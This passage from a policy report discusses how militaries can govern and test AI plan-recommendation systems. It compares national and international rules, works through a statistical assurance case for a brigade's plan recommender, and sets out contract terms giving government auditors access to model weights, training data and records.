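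Other commitments clearly cover decision support but are voluntary. More than 50 states have endorsed an American-led declaration from 2023, which calls for well-defined uses, auditable methods and testing throughout a system's life. About 60 states, but not China, supported a "blueprint for action" at a summit in Seoul in 2024. At the following summit, in Spain in February 2026, only about a third of the governments present endorsed the final declaration, and the United States and China did not. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

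| Rule | Is it binding? | Evidence required | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, for weapons | Realistic tests and legal review; senior approval for most autonomous weapons | Congress learns of waivers |
| US AI principles and tenets | Departmental policy, loosely worded | Testing and auditable methods, in no set amount | GAO can audit |
| US presidential memorandum | Yes, for agencies, but not in court | Testing and verification by standard methods | Only if officials publish the methods and results |
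| Britain's JSP 936 | Yes, within the ministry | Risk assessment and evidence throughout the system's life | Parliament can ask questions |
| NATO principles | Politically | Each member decides | Depends on the member |
| Chinese Party command | Yes | No public test standard | No |
| Article 36 | Yes, for parties | Legal review of new weapons and methods | Only if the government publishes it |
| 2023 declaration | No | Testing and auditable methods | No inspections |

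### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is good enough for a stated use. It contains a claim, the reasoning and evidence for it, and the remaining doubts. Engineers have long written such cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. The format suits a system that nobody can inspect, because the writers must say which steps rest on assumptions.

Suppose a brigade wants to use a plan recommender for movements in desert terrain, with at least two hours to review each plan. The claim is that fewer than 1 in 100 of the system's plans will be both seriously wrong and approved by the staff. The argument is a multiplication:

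share of plans that are wrong and approved = share that are wrong × share of wrong plans that the staff misses

To estimate the first number, government testers run 1,000 scenarios that the developers have never seen and find 12 seriously wrong plans. That is 1.2 percent, with a 95 percent upper bound of about 1.9 percent. To estimate the second, they plant 60 wrong plans among good ones in a staff trial. The officers miss 18, or 30 percent, with a 95 percent upper bound of about 41 percent. Multiplying the upper bounds gives 0.8 percent, which is below the limit. The chance that either bound is too low is at most 10 percent.

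The weakest step is the assumption that officers catch the system's own mistakes as often as the planted ones. People wrote the planted mistakes, but a trained policy may make errors that look fine to an expert. If the officers miss all of those, the final figure could be as high as 1.9 percent, which is too high to support the claim.

A good reviewer would therefore ask the testers to repeat the staff trial with the 12 wrong plans that the system itself produced. Even if the officers missed only 4 of them, the upper bound on the share missed would be about 61 percent, because 12 is a small sample. The product would be about 1.2 percent, which is still too high. The testers would have to search for more of the system's mistakes before anyone could approve the system.

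The case must also list sources of uncertainty that calculation cannot remove, such as errors in the simulator and weaknesses that only a real enemy would find.

Someone has to supply each piece of evidence, and someone else must have the power to reject it:

| Evidence | Who supplies it | Who may reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Training records and a working copy of the policy | Supplier | Government test team |
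| Results on withheld scenarios | Government test team | Reviewer outside the programme |
| Comparison of the simulator with field measurements | Army engineers | Reviewer outside the programme |
| Staff trial with wrong plans | Specialists in human performance | Reviewer outside the programme |
| The whole case, including its doubts | Programme manager | The general who will answer for the system's use |

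The programme manager shouldn't be able to overrule the outside reviewer, because a late system damages the manager's career more directly than a bad plan the system produces several years later. The general may approve the system despite a doubt the reviewer has raised, but has to sign for that decision.

Approval should lapse when the case no longer describes the system or its use. The triggers can borrow from Directive 3000.09:

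- The developers change the network's weights.
- The brigade moves to different terrain or takes on a different kind of mission.
- The enemy adopts a new tactic or weapon that could affect the plans.
- The staff has less than two hours to review a plan.
- Reviewers find nine or more seriously wrong plans in any batch of 200.

The last trigger is based on the test results. If 2 percent of plans are wrong, a batch of 200 will contain an average of four wrong ones, and nine or more only about once in fifty batches. One brigade might need years to produce 200 plans, so the army should combine the records of every brigade that uses the same version of the system.

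An assurance case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that it had failed to identify the danger, partly because the people involved already assumed the aircraft was safe. Giving an approver the power to reject evidence therefore helps only if someone reads that evidence expecting to find faults.

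### Supplier secrecy and audit rights

Government testers can't run a policy that its supplier refuses to hand over, so much of the assurance case depends on the contract. ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon's new software instruction requires contracts to provide enough intellectual property and data rights to operate, maintain, modify and secure the software. This should help, but a supplier could argue that the government can do all of these things without the reward function or the list of training battles.

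The same instruction sets firmer rules for AI tools that help write software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, suppliers of approved tools must let designated authorities audit and monitor how the tools are used. Software teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. A system that recommends military plans needs at least as much scrutiny as these tools.

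The Pentagon has also drafted disclosure terms for language models, to help buyers check whether a model is truthful and politically neutral. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, which relies on DefenseScoop's reporting, describes the templates in an October 2026 memo. The underlying White House rules mention disclosing system prompts, fine-tuning and filters that a reseller has added. A tester looking for a tendency to recommend force would want the same information. But those rules don't apply to national security systems, and it is unclear how the Pentagon's templates treat such systems.

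The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Its main purpose is to keep suppliers from cutting off the armed forces, but it also helps testers. If a supplier could update the model without approval, the brigade would be using a version that nobody had tested. The drawback is that a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault needs an official's approval before switching the system off.

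Suppliers have some good reasons for secrecy. Trained weights can be expensive to produce and easy to copy, and secrecy keeps an enemy from practising against an exact copy of the system. Auditors can still test the policy on government computers in a secure building and take out only their results.

A contract for a plan recommender should therefore give the government:

- a working copy of every version, including its weights
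- the reward function, the simulator settings and a list of the training battles
- complete records of what the system received and recommended
- notice of each update, with enough time to repeat the tests
- permission for an outside auditor to use all of this and report failures without the supplier's consent

Pentagon officials told GAO that departmental policy did not require them to collect lessons from AI purchases, such as which contract terms on data rights or testing were useful. Buyers may therefore not learn from each other, and each may have to find out for themselves that a missing clause prevents an audit.

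Buyers have the most leverage before they sign a contract, while other suppliers are still competing for the work. By May 2026, the Pentagon had authorised eight companies to provide leading AI models on its most secret networks, up from one, according to Kane and Chaudhry. If one company refuses an audit, a buyer who needs a language model can now turn to another.
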